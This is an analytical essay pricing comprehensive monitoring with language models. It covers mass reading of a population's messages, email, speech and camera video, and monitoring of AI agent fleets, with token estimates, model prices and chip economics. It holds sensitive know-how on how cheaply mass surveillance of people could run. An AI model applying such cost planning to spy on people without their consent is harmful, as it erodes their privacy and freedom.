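# Inference costs and the affordability of comprehensive AI monitoring

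## Two kinds of monitoring and the sum that prices them

Comprehensive monitoring means having an AI model analyze every item in a stream of text, speech or activity. The stream may be what a population writes and says, or what a company's AI agents do (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks step by step with little supervision). Companies sell the use of such models by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word, so whether someone can afford comprehensive monitoring depends largely on the price per token. The highest price they can afford depends on how much there is to read, how many times the model has to read it, what it costs to follow up the items it flags, and how much money is available.

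Most monitoring has not been comprehensive. An auditor who samples reads one email in a thousand and guesses at the rest, and a detective who targets picks a suspect and ignores everybody else. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, describe how the United States moved after the attacks of September 2001 from targeted methods, such as individual wiretaps, to mass ones, such as tapping the internet's backbone. They quote slogans from an internal National Security Agency (NSA) presentation, including "Collect it All" and "Process it All". Processing everything is much harder than collecting it. An agency that stores a billion phone records and searches them for a few hundred names has a comprehensive archive, but its reading is still targeted. While reading was expensive, the economic problem was whom to pick, and research addressed that problem. *On the Practical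 Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing intercepted traffic, cites earlier work by Danezis and Wittneben that used social network theory to model target selection.

### Tokens and their prices

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, so 75 words make roughly 100 tokens. The ratio varies between languages and between models. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that Gemini models convert all input to tokens, including images.

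Inference means running a trained model. Sellers usually quote an input price for each million tokens the model reads and an output price, often several times higher, for each million it writes. Some models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI bills that hidden reasoning as output. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more for the same job if it reasons at greater length.

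An example from materials science shows how input and output prices combine. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) reports the cost of extracting data from 278 publications with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The average publication took 257,196 input tokens at $2.50 per million, or 64 cents, and 52,362 output tokens at $10 per million, or 52 cents. The whole set cost about $324. Output made up a sixth of the tokens but nearly half of the cost. Human readers paid $20 an hour would have cost $2,002, at 21.6 minutes per publication.

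A sixfold saving looks modest, probably because the software fed the same text to the model many times, wrapped in instructions. A journal article of 10,000 words is only about 13,000 tokens, but the token count was a quarter of a million. Monitoring should require the model to write far less, because there is usually nothing to report, but it may require just as much rereading.

### People and AI fleets

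Human time limits how much a population can write and say. People sleep, talk for only part of the day, and don't type faster when computer chips get cheaper. A country's total is very large but changes slowly, roughly in step with its population.

An AI fleet, meaning all the AI agents that one company or country runs, has no such ceiling, and its output grows as computing gets cheaper. *The Token Tax*, a paper from the software vendor Iterate.ai, reports that Meta employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days. It argues that companies' AI bills keep rising even as the price per token falls, because staff and agents use the models more and more. The Meta figure calls for some caution because it comes from a vendor, and because Meta displayed usage on an internal leaderboard, which may have encouraged people to run up the count, but the upward trend in usage is harder to dispute.

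The difference matters because if the price keeps falling, monitoring a population will eventually fit within any fixed budget. With a fleet, the same fall lets the owner run more agents, which produce more to read. The more useful figure for a fleet is therefore the monitoring overhead, the cost of monitoring the agents divided by the cost of running them.

### The sum

The yearly cost of either kind of monitoring is a product of four numbers, plus the cost of dealing with alarms:

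C = N × T × r × p + A

Here N is the number of sources (people or agents), T is the number of tokens each source produces in a year, and p is the price per token. A is the cost of having a person or a stronger model check the first model's alarms.

The factor r is the number of tokens the model reads for each token a source produces. It exceeds one whenever the model reads anything besides the new text, such as instructions on what to look for or earlier messages in a conversation. AGAT Software's *AI Cost Estimate*, a vendor's estimate of the cost of checking what staff upload and send to AI services, assumes 1,750 tokens for an average document and 10,000 for an average prompt. The prompt figure is so high because it covers the full request, including everything that software adds to the employee's question. Checking only the typed words would cost less but would miss anything in the added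 material.

Strictly, p should blend the input and output prices. AGAT Software allows 50 output tokens for each verdict, which at the GPT-4o prices above adds about 11% to the cost of reading the document and 2% to the cost of reading the prompt. The input price alone is therefore a fair approximation for long items with short verdicts, but a poor one for one-line messages that the model judges one at a time, where the output can cost more than the input.

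Setting the cost equal to a budget B and solving for the price gives the threshold price:

p* = (B − A) / (N × T × r)

At any price above p*, the buyer has to read less or find more money. Because the alarm cost is in the numerator, the threshold price is zero if checking alarms would use up the whole budget, and even free inference would not make the monitoring affordable.

Take a company of 1,000 people that wants a model to read everything its staff write on its systems and say in recorded meetings. The figures here are invented, and round for the sake of the arithmetic. Each employee produces 6,000 words, or 8,000 tokens, on each of 250 working days. That makes 2 million tokens a year per person and 2 billion for the company. The model reads each person's day in one go, together with another 8,000 tokens of instructions and earlier correspondence, so r is 2 and the model reads 4 billion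 tokens a year. At $2.50 per million, the reading costs $10,000. (The verdicts, at 50 tokens for each person's day, add $125, which the rest of the example ignores.)

Now suppose the model flags 2% of those days, or 5,000 a year. If each alarm takes someone 15 minutes to check at $20 an hour, checking costs $25,000 a year and brings the total to $35,000. A budget of $50,000 would leave $25,000 for inference, so the threshold price is $25,000 divided by 4 billion tokens, or $6.25 per million.

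In this example, a lower reading price soon makes little difference to the total. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, puts the price of a fairly good open model at 10 cents per million input tokens. At that price, the company's reading bill drops from $10,000 to $400, but the total drops only from $35,000 to $25,400 because the alarms still cost $25,000. If the model flagged 4% of days instead of 2%, the alarms alone would use up the $50,000.

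Human readers would need about 104,000 hours to read the same year of words at 240 words a minute, which would cost $2.1 million at $20 an hour. In the fleet case, Meta's reported 73.7 trillion tokens in a month are about 18,000 times what the model in this example reads in a year. Reading them once at $2.50 per million tokens would cost about $184 million.

### Which limit binds

Several things can hold monitoring back at once, and the largest cost may not be the one that matters. Development economists call the limit that matters the binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) model an economy with many distortions and a government that can fix only a few of them. Each distortion has a multiplier, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if that distortion shrank slightly, leaving aside any effect on the others. λ is zero for a constraint that does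 not bind. They advise reformers to target the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do very little for growth in a country that lacks demand for investment.

The binding constraint on monitoring is the limit whose loosening would increase the amount of monitoring. Suppose a government can obtain only a tenth of its citizens' messages and already pays for a model to read all of that tenth. Halving the price of inference would save it money but add no monitoring, even if inference were its largest expense. Knock-on effects complicate this, as they do in the economists' model, because a government that reads more messages also raises more alarms and needs more people to check them.

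According to the Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group, a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive, which gives a rough way to spot one. Human readers, at $2.1 million for a company of 1,000 people, fit that description well. A model at $10,000 does not obviously fit it, although it might if applied to a whole country.

The claim that needs testing has two halves. Labour was once the binding constraint on comprehensive monitoring, and the cost of inference now is.

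The security technologist Bruce Schneier first stated the idea clearly in December 2023, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. He distinguishes surveillance from spying with the example of a private detective, who under surveillance would report where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, but when spying would plant a bug and report what the person said. Phones, payment cards and apps long ago made surveillance cheap and automatic. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Schneier expected AI to remove that need, since a model can summarise a meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic, and anyone can run as many copies of it as they like. In these terms, comprehensive monitoring is mostly spying. The expensive step is understanding the data, and collecting it is a separate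 problem. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) repeats the argument for a law journal and cites the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal on how the high cost of labour historically limited what the state could watch.

There is good evidence that labour once limited even the collection of data. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, compared the costs of several ways of following a suspect for 28 days, the period at issue in *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a car. A covert team in five cars cost $275 an hour, the GPS device cost 36 cents an hour, and location data from the cheapest phone company cost 4 cents an hour. They quote Justice Samuel Alito's observation in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Their figures leave out the cost of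 reviewing the data, which may matter little for a car's movements but is the main expense for conversations.

The cost of storage fell steeply for decades, so agencies could keep material that nobody had time to look at. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the NSA's programmes, recalls that the agency had spent billions of dollars and could point to one result, the detection of an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. In his account, the NSA was gathering more than the government could analyse in real time. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also discusses this limit in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every public conversation, and that the difficulty of sorting through so much material used to be an obstacle.

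The second half of the claim, that the price of inference has replaced labour as the limit, has much thinner support, and none of these writers shows it. Schneier names privacy law as what could still restrain mass spying. Dwarkesh says that the manpower bottleneck "goes away with AI" and then estimates the cost of watching every camera in America, which at least treats money as an obstacle for now. Ball calls all-pervasive surveillance "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone", which combines two different constraints.

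The most direct support comes from *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), which compares the cost of analysing a month of video from 100 cameras using self-hosted models, paid access to a company's model, and human workers. It concludes that large-scale inference is too expensive for most organisations. But its self-hosting estimate uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, as the benchmark, and prices have changed considerably since then. The conclusion also doesn't cover the few states with the largest intelligence budgets. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, finds that intelligence agencies already appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. Because they do this almost entirely in secret, outsiders cannot observe whether a lower price would lead them to read more.

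## How many tokens a population produces

The cost formula starts with N, the number of sources, and T, the number of tokens each one produces in a year. For the United States, N is about 342 million people. Nobody publishes T, so an estimator has to add up separate streams: text messages, email, social media posts, phone calls, speech in general, and video from cameras. Each stream needs a count of items or minutes, a correction for anything counted twice or by mistake, and a conversion into tokens.

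### Converting words, sound and pictures

OpenAI's rule of 100 tokens to 75 words works well for ordinary English prose but can be badly wrong for machine-produced text. GDELT Project's *Behind The Scenes* describes running a Gemini model over the captions of 1.4 million hours of television news. The captions held a little over 10 billion spoken words, or about 13 billion tokens by OpenAI's rule, but the model processed 38 billion. They also contained 104 billion characters, or ten per word, which is nearly twice what English words and spaces need. The files therefore probably included time codes or other markup, which almost tripled the token count. An estimator who has real data can avoid this error by running a sample through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

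The same message also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Developers build a tokenizer from a large body of text and assign single tokens to the most frequent character sequences. Most of that text is usually English, so a common English word is a single token, while a word from a language that rarely appears in the text is split into several. A message in Burmese or Amharic may need several times as many tokens as its English translation. The correction for the United States is small. About a fifth of residents speak a language other than English at home, mostly Spanish, and if everything they wrote needed 30% more tokens, the national total would rise by 6%.

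If software transcribes a conversation before the model receives it, a minute of speech at 150 words makes about 200 tokens. A model can also take in the recording directly. Google's guide to counting tokens gives a rate of 32 tokens per second of audio for Gemini models, or 1,920 a minute, including any silence.

According to the same guide, a small image counts as 258 tokens. Gemini cuts a larger image into tiles, each of which also counts as 258 tokens. Video is a series of images, so its token count depends on how many frames the model processes and in how much detail. Other companies' models use different rates.

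### Text messages and chat

According to *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025) by CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, Americans exchanged nearly 2.2 trillion ordinary text and picture messages (SMS and MMS) in 2024. That is 17.6 messages per person per day, but it is unclear whether the carriers counted each message once, or both when it was sent and when it was received. If they counted twice, people sent only 8.8 a day each. The total presumably also includes login codes, delivery notices and advertising, which no person typed.

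RCS, the standard replacing SMS, adds a little. Google's *A billion RCS messages are sent every day in the U.S* (2025) implies about three messages per person a day. That may be too low. Android Authority's *One carrier is responsible for most RCS messages in the US* (2025) reports that, according to T-Mobile, its customers sent 613 million a day, only 383 million of them through Google's servers. If Google counted only the messages on its servers, as T-Mobile maintains, the national figure is at least 3.6 per person a day.

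Messages on chat apps are harder to count. Fortune (2024) reported that WhatsApp had 100 million monthly users in the United States in 2024. The Outlier (2024) put WhatsApp's worldwide traffic at about 100 billion messages a day from two billion users, or 50 each. At that rate, American users would send 15 messages a day per US resident. They probably send fewer, because WhatsApp is not the usual way to message in America. But none of these counts includes Apple's iMessage, which Fortune describes as dominating the American market together with traditional texting. Assuming that these two errors offset each other gives a central estimate of 36 messages a day.

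The evidence on message length is weak. In TextAnywhere's survey of British texters, *How many words do we text in a lifetime?*, 42% of respondents put their average message at 11 to 25 words and 32% at 6 to 10. The midpoints of the survey's bands give a mean of about 21 words, but TextAnywhere sells text messaging services, and respondents may forget how often they send very short messages. At a more cautious 15 words, or 20 tokens, per message, the 36 messages make 720 tokens a day.

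Workplace chat adds to this, by an amount that depends heavily on how many people receive each message. The average worker on Microsoft's office software receives 153 Teams messages per weekday. If every message had one recipient, workers would also write an average of 153 each. If the average message went to ten colleagues, they would write about 15. If a fifth of the population works this way, their chat comes to between 40 and 440 tokens per person per day, averaged over the whole population and all seven days of the week. A monitor at the server could read each message once, while one that read every inbox separately would read a message to ten colleagues ten times.

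Counting devices would be similarly misleading. CTIA's *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025 than in the Entire 4G Decade* (2026) reports more than 600 million wireless connections, but 46% of the devices on the networks are not phones. Multiplying a typical phone's messages by the number of connections would roughly double the total.

### Email

People write only a small part of the world's email. Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) forecasts 392.5 billion emails a day worldwide in 2026 and 4.73 billion users, which is 83 emails a day per user. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 45% of the previous year's email as spam, which leaves 46. Machines generate more than 90% of email that isn't spam, according to *Unsubscription* (2018), a conference paper on mailing lists, so people write fewer than five of the 83. TechRadar's *'Email is at an inflection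 point'* reports a higher share from the web host Hostinger, which found that people write 13% of all email. That would be 11 a day per user, though at least some of Hostinger's data comes from its own customers' inboxes.

Applying a world average to every American is crude. Small children have no email, and office workers have more than average (they receive 117 a day, in Microsoft's data). Radicati Group's term "sent/received" is also as ambiguous as CTIA's "exchanged".

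*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) measured the length of replies between pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. The mean was 153 words, the median 43, and the most common length five. Total volume should be estimated from the mean, because a few long emails hold much of the text and the median would undercount it by more than 70%. At 153 words, or 204 tokens, per email, the four or five emails that people write come to about 900 tokens per user per day. Without any filtering, 83 emails of that length would come to 17,000 tokens.

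Kooti and colleagues removed the earlier messages that mail programs paste below a reply. Including them would have made the count far higher. In a thread of four equally long emails, each quoting everything before it, the text adds up to ten emails' worth (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or two and a half times what people wrote. The average thread in their data had 3.76 emails. Forwarding and long recipient lists also duplicate text. An email to 20 people, for example, sits in 20 inboxes as well as the sender's outbox.

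Someone estimating how many tokens a population produces can leave out machine-made mail, but it is less clear that a monitor can ignore it. Software can recognise a million copies of a newsletter and have the model read only one. But if the monitor skipped everything that looked like advertising, people could hide messages by disguising them as ads.

### Social media posts

Public posts add relatively few tokens per person. Twitter, now X, long quoted 500 million posts a day worldwide. At 40 tokens each, that is 20 billion tokens, or only 58 per American per day even if Americans wrote every post. If they wrote a fifth of the posts, it would be about 12. Comments and posts on other platforms add an unknown amount, so the central value of 100 and the high value of 500 in the table below are both guesses. Neither includes posted pictures and videos, which need far more tokens than the words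 do.

### Phone calls and all speech

Americans spent over 2.4 trillion minutes on mobile calls in 2024, by CTIA's count, or 19 minutes per person per day. At 200 tokens a minute, the transcripts would come to 3,800 tokens per person per day. The number might again be half that, because a ten-minute call between two mobile customers may be counted as twenty minutes. It might also be higher, because the total excludes calls through WhatsApp, FaceTime or meeting software. The rate of 200 tokens a minute assumes 150 words a minute, which may be too high for calls with pauses and hold music. The GDELT Project's broadcasts, which include music and breaks, average about 120 words a minute.

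Researchers have measured speech of all kinds directly. Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) had 396 students, most of them in Austin, Texas, carry a recorder that switched on at intervals through the day. Women spoke an average of 16,215 words a day and men 15,669. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 from 22 studies, and found averages of 13,349 words for women and 11,950 for men.

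The method relies on a good deal of extrapolation. A typical recorder ran for 30 seconds every 12 minutes, and transcribers typed only what the wearer said. The researchers converted the average per recording to an hourly rate and multiplied it by the number of hours a person is awake, which they set at 17 for adults. Someone who spoke eight words per recording, for example, would be estimated to speak 960 words an hour and 16,320 a day. Participants had on average less than three hours of recordings each.

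The participants' ages and a decline in speech over time also affect a national estimate, in opposite directions. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) gives averages of 21,845 words for women and 18,570 for men between 25 and 64. That group makes up about half of the American population but only a third of the participants, so a sample that matched the country would probably show more speech. Mehl said in an interview for *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) that the average was 12,700 words and had fallen by 338 words a year from 2005 to 2019. He has no later data, but if the average was 16,000 words in 2005 and kept falling at that rate, it would be about 8,900 by 2026.

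A person who speaks 12,700 words a day produces about 17,000 tokens of transcribed speech. This includes the person's half of any phone call, so adding calls separately would count them twice. Counting only each person's own speech also avoids the duplication that would occur in a real system where everyone carried a microphone, since a remark at a dinner for six would appear in six recordings.

Most of a day's audio contains nothing to transcribe. Speaking 12,700 words takes about 85 minutes, or 8% of 17 waking hours. At 32 tokens a second, a model given the whole recording would process nearly 2 million tokens per person per day, more than a hundred times the length of the transcript. Removing silence and other people's voices first would reduce this to about 160,000 tokens.

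### Cameras

A camera produces pictures at the same rate whether or not anything is happening in front of it, so its token count is the number of frames processed times the tokens per frame. The United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, and Dwarkesh assumes 100 million. If a model processes one small frame from a camera every ten seconds, that adds up to 8,640 frames and 2.2 million tokens a day. For 100 million cameras, the total is about 650,000 tokens per resident per day.

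The number of frames needed depends on what the operator wants to find. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a view ten metres wide in about seven seconds. At one frame a second, that person appears in about seven frames. One frame every ten seconds would miss about three in ten such walkers, and one a minute would miss nearly nine in ten. Any of these rates would be enough to detect a car parked all night. Following quick hand movements could require several frames a second, and full video usually has about 30.

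Resolution also affects the token count. A frame of 258 tokens may be enough to show that someone is there, but reading a distant number plate could take an image of four tiles, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Google has offered a low-resolution video setting that uses about 70 tokens a frame.

The lowest reasonable combination is 70 million cameras, each producing one 70-token frame a minute, which gives 21,000 tokens per resident per day. With 100 million cameras, each producing one 1,000-token frame a second, the figure is 25 million, about 1,200 times as many. Frame rate accounts for a factor of 60, resolution for a factor of 14, and uncertainty about the number of cameras for a factor of only 1.4. Many frames would show an empty corridor, so software that dropped unchanged frames would greatly reduce the count.

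### Low, central and high values

The low values for messages and email assume that the published counts include both sent and received messages. The low value for messages also leaves out chat apps and sets the average length at 10 words. The high value for messages doubles the 36 messages to allow for iMessage and other apps, uses the survey's mean of 21 words, and adds the larger figure for workplace chat. The high value for email that people write uses Hostinger's 13%, and the high value for all email assumes that everybody receives as much as an office worker. The low value for speech extends the decline to 2026, and the high value applies the average for ages 25 to 64 to everybody. The low value for untranscribed audio covers only the wearer's speech, and the high value covers recording around the clock. The yearly totals multiply the rounded daily figures by 342 million people and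 365 days.

| Stream | Per person per day, low | Central | High | US per year (trillions), low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages and chat | 150 | 800 | 2,500 | 19 | 100 | 310 |
| Email that people write | 500 | 900 | 2,200 | 62 | 110 | 270 |
| Social media posts | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1 | 12 | 62 |
| All speech, transcribed | 12,000 | 17,000 | 27,000 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 3,400 |
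| **Total of the four rows above** | 13,000 | 19,000 | 32,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Phone calls alone, transcribed | 1,900 | 3,800 | 7,700 | 240 | 470 | 960 |
| All email, with spam and automated mail | 8,500 | 17,000 | 24,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Speech as untranscribed audio | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,800,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 21,000 | 650,000 | 25,000,000 | 2,600 | 81,000 | 3,100,000 |

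Speech makes up about nine tenths of the central total for words, so although the data on texting is poor, doubling the estimate for messages would raise that total by only 4%. Cameras produce about 360 times as many tokens as all the writing in the central case, nearly 5,000 times as many in the high case, and about 30 times as many in the low case. In the low case, however, they produce less than twice as many tokens as writing and speech together.

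## What it costs to have a model read a token

In late 2026, companies charge between about one cent and eight dollars for a widely available model to read a million tokens. An average American writes and says 19,000 tokens a day. Reading them all once would cost 69 cents a year at ten cents per million tokens, or $55 a year at eight dollars per million. These sums leave out the instructions that accompany each item, the model's answers and the transcription of speech, any of which can cost more than the reading.

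### Prices for three classes of model

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) classes models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens as economy, those between $0.50 and $5 as mid-range, and those above $5 as flagship. The cheapest of the 318 models in its March 2026 data were from the company Liquid and cost $0.01 per million input tokens.

Many of the cheapest models are small and open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so several companies may sell access to the same one. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights, costs about 4 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens. The larger Gemma 4 31B costs about 12 and 37 cents. Some closed models, which customers can use but not download, cost about the same. GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents for input and 50 cents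 for output, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

In the middle of the range, *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives $2 for input and $10 for output. Google's prices in this range are partly promotional. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75, with both prices due to double on January 1, 2027. Gemini 4 Argon was due to go from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on December 1. The later prices are the better basis for a budget that covers several years of monitoring.

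The strongest models cost several times more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, and ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's competing model.

Providers offer two large discounts, one for cached input and one for batch jobs. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, such as an instruction that opens every request. Batch jobs are jobs that can wait, and they typically cost half the standard price. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports this discount for OpenAI, and Morph reports it for Google. The two discounts can be combined. Anthropic's rate card for its previous generation of models lists input to Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million tokens at the standard price, 25 cents if cached, and 12.5 cents if cached in a batch job.

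| Model | Class | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch input | Batch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Small, open-weight | $0.04 | varies by seller | $0.08 | varies by seller | varies by seller |
| GPT-6 Luna | Cheapest closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Mid-range | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strongest | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $4.00 | $20.00 |

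All prices are per million tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol is the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Sol and has the same standard prices. The batch prices for Claude Fable 5.2 are half the standard rates, on the assumption that Anthropic still offers that discount.

A higher price doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models would save money in security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible cyberattacks. Among the hosted models it surveys, price and accuracy on security benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). One model that cost $3 per million input tokens averaged 58%, while one that cost 15 cents averaged 87%. This is weak evidence about monitoring, because the benchmarks were mainly multiple-choice questions and many of the models are now obsolete, but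 it is a reason to test cheap models before paying for an expensive one.

### The price of an hour of speech

Most text models need a transcript before they can analyse speech. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists prices of 0.3 to 0.6 cents a minute (18 to 36 cents an hour) for transcribing a recording and 1.7 cents a minute ($1.02 an hour) for live transcription.

An hour of continuous speech makes about 12,000 tokens of text, so the cheapest of these prices, 18 cents an hour, works out to $15 per million tokens of transcript. That is 150 times the price of having GPT-6 Luna read the transcript and nearly twice the price of having Claude Fable 5.2 read it. Transcribing the 85 minutes that an average person talks each day would cost about $93 a year, and having GPT-6 Luna read the transcripts would cost 62 cents a year.

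Some models accept audio directly, but audio tokens tend to cost more than text tokens. OpenAI charges $32 per million audio tokens for its main real-time voice model and $4 per million text tokens. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio for its live-translation model, or 90,000 an hour. At $3.50 per million tokens, the input alone costs about 32 cents an hour, so using audio directly is no cheaper than transcribing it first in this case.

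These are prices for hosted services. An agency that ran an open-weight speech recognition model on its own chips would probably pay much less than $93 per person. For a buyer who relies on hosted services, transcription is by far the larger part of the cost of monitoring speech.

### Why reading costs less than writing

For each of the three closed models in the table, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, mainly because of how the chips work. Erdil (2025) modelled these costs for the research group Epoch AI in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, using the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the main example.

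To process one token, the chip performs about two arithmetic operations for every weight in the model, a multiplication and an addition. It first has to fetch the weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can fetch at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so fetching the whole model takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 16 microseconds. A chip that processed one token at a time would therefore spend over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

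The remedy is to process many tokens each time the chip fetches the weights. Engineers call this set of tokens a batch, which has nothing to do with the batch discount. In Erdil's simplest version of the model, the time per token is:

seconds per token = max( w × P / (b × M), 2 × P / F )

The chip time needed to read a token is the larger of Pw/(bM) and 2P/F, where P is the number of weights, w the number of bytes per weight, b the batch size in tokens, M the memory speed in bytes per second, and F the number of arithmetic operations per second. The first term is the token's share of the time spent fetching the weights, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which is the same at any batch size. Only the larger term counts because the chip can fetch weights and do arithmetic at the same time. On an H100 at two bytes per weight, the terms are equal at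 a batch of about 300 tokens, and larger batches don't reduce the cost further. If the chip costs $2 an hour, an 8-billion-weight model costs about $2.70 per million tokens at a batch size of one and slightly under one cent at 300.

When a model reads, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of tokens together. Even a single document can fill a batch. A model writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A chip writing a single answer therefore has to fetch all the weights again for every token.

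Providers get around this by writing many customers' answers at once, in a batch that contains one token from each answer. But a larger batch can make every customer wait longer, and it increases the traffic between chips when a model is spread over several of them. Erdil estimates that an H100 running Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, uses about 17% of its practical arithmetic capacity when the model writes and probably 50% or more when it reads. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output. For short texts, Erdil gives a wider range, with output costing three to five times as much as input, and current list prices are at the top of that range.

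Writing is even more expensive when the text is very long. As a model reads, the chip stores intermediate results for every token, and it has to fetch all of them for each token the model writes. Each text has its own stored results, so a larger batch doesn't spread this cost. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that a text of 100,000 tokens requires 36 gigabytes of stored results. At $2 per chip-hour, fetching them costs about $6 per million output tokens, before any other expense. That adds only 0.03 cents to the cost of a 50-token verdict, but it would add noticeably to the cost of a monitor that wrote long reports on long records. Some newer designs store less per token; DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much.

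Monitoring is therefore a fairly cheap use of a model, because it is mostly reading and much of it can wait until the operator has enough requests to fill a batch.

### Running a model on one's own chips

An operator who owns or rents chips pays by the hour instead of by the token. The conversion is simple:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip / millions of tokens per hour

Casoria and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $8 an hour and that a model with 8 billion weights processes 3,000 tokens a second on it. That is 10.8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.74, or seven times what OpenAI charges for input to GPT-6 Luna.

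| Cost of chip per hour | 3,000 tokens a second | 5,100 tokens a second | 22,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $0.74 | $0.44 | $0.10 |
| $2 | $0.19 | $0.11 | $0.03 |

To break even at 10 cents per million tokens, a seller of such a model would need to process about 22,000 tokens a second on a chip that costs $8 an hour, or about 5,600 on one that costs $2 an hour. Market prices near 10 cents therefore imply that sellers process many more tokens per second on each chip than Casoria and colleagues assume, pay much less for the chip, or both.

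Casoria and colleagues probably use too high a price and too low a speed. Their $8 an hour is the average on-demand price of a single H100 at the three largest cloud companies, which charge from $6.88 to $10.92. Erdil uses $2. Casoria and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound on cost because it ignores batching and caching, but their speed of 3,000 tokens a second must include some batching, since an H100 writing one answer at a time with this model could manage only about 200. They cite an industry benchmark in which one H100 wrote 5,100 tokens a second. They also apply their 3,000 to reading, which should be much faster than writing. Scaling Erdil's figures for Llama 3 70B down to 8 billion weights gives about 22,000 input tokens a second at half of practical capacity.

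Liquid's price of one cent per million tokens is harder to match. On a chip that costs $2 an hour, it would require about 56,000 tokens a second, more than the 44,000 that the same scaling gives at full practical capacity. A seller could charge that little by using a smaller model, lower-precision weights or cheaper chips, or it could be selling at a loss.

Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured the cost of running several models on their own chips, two Nvidia A800s. They put the cost of owning each chip at $0.79 an hour, of which $0.64 was depreciation over three years and the rest was electricity and maintenance. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took 781 seconds to complete a set of 2,993 medical tasks when the chips handled eight requests at a time, and 164 seconds when they handled 128. The cost of the set fell from 34 cents to 7 cents, and the lower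 figure works out to 3.8 cents per million tokens of input and output combined.

They nevertheless chose 64 requests at a time as the best setting for this model, because at 128 each answer appeared at fewer than 20 tokens a second, too slowly for a doctor waiting at a screen. Nobody is waiting for a monitor that reviews yesterday's messages, so it could use the cheaper setting of 128.

The $0.79 figure is optimistic because it leaves out the rest of the server, networking and staff, and holds only if the chip is busy around the clock. If the chip were busy 70% of the time, each useful hour would cost about $1.13. Comparable chips rent for $2.82 to $5.64 an hour, which would raise the 3.8 cents to roughly 14 to 27 cents.

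Idle time matters even more for small operators. The invented company of 1,000 people had 4 billion tokens to read in a year, which would take one chip about 370 hours at 3,000 tokens a second. Renting an H100 at $8 an hour for those hours would cost about $3,000. Keeping it all year would cost $70,000, or $17.50 per million tokens. Reading everything with GPT-6 Luna would cost $400. Casoria and colleagues also find that self-hosting rarely pays at the volumes of a typical security centre. Self-hosting makes more sense for an operator that has enough text to keep many chips busy or that cannot send its data to an outside company.

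### The cost of repeating the instruction

For short messages, the instruction can be much longer than the message. Suppose a 15-token text message comes with a 500-token instruction. The model reads 515 tokens, about 34 times as many as the message contains, so r in the cost formula is about 34. For someone who sends 36 messages a day, the instructions total 18,000 tokens, almost as many as the person writes and says in a day.

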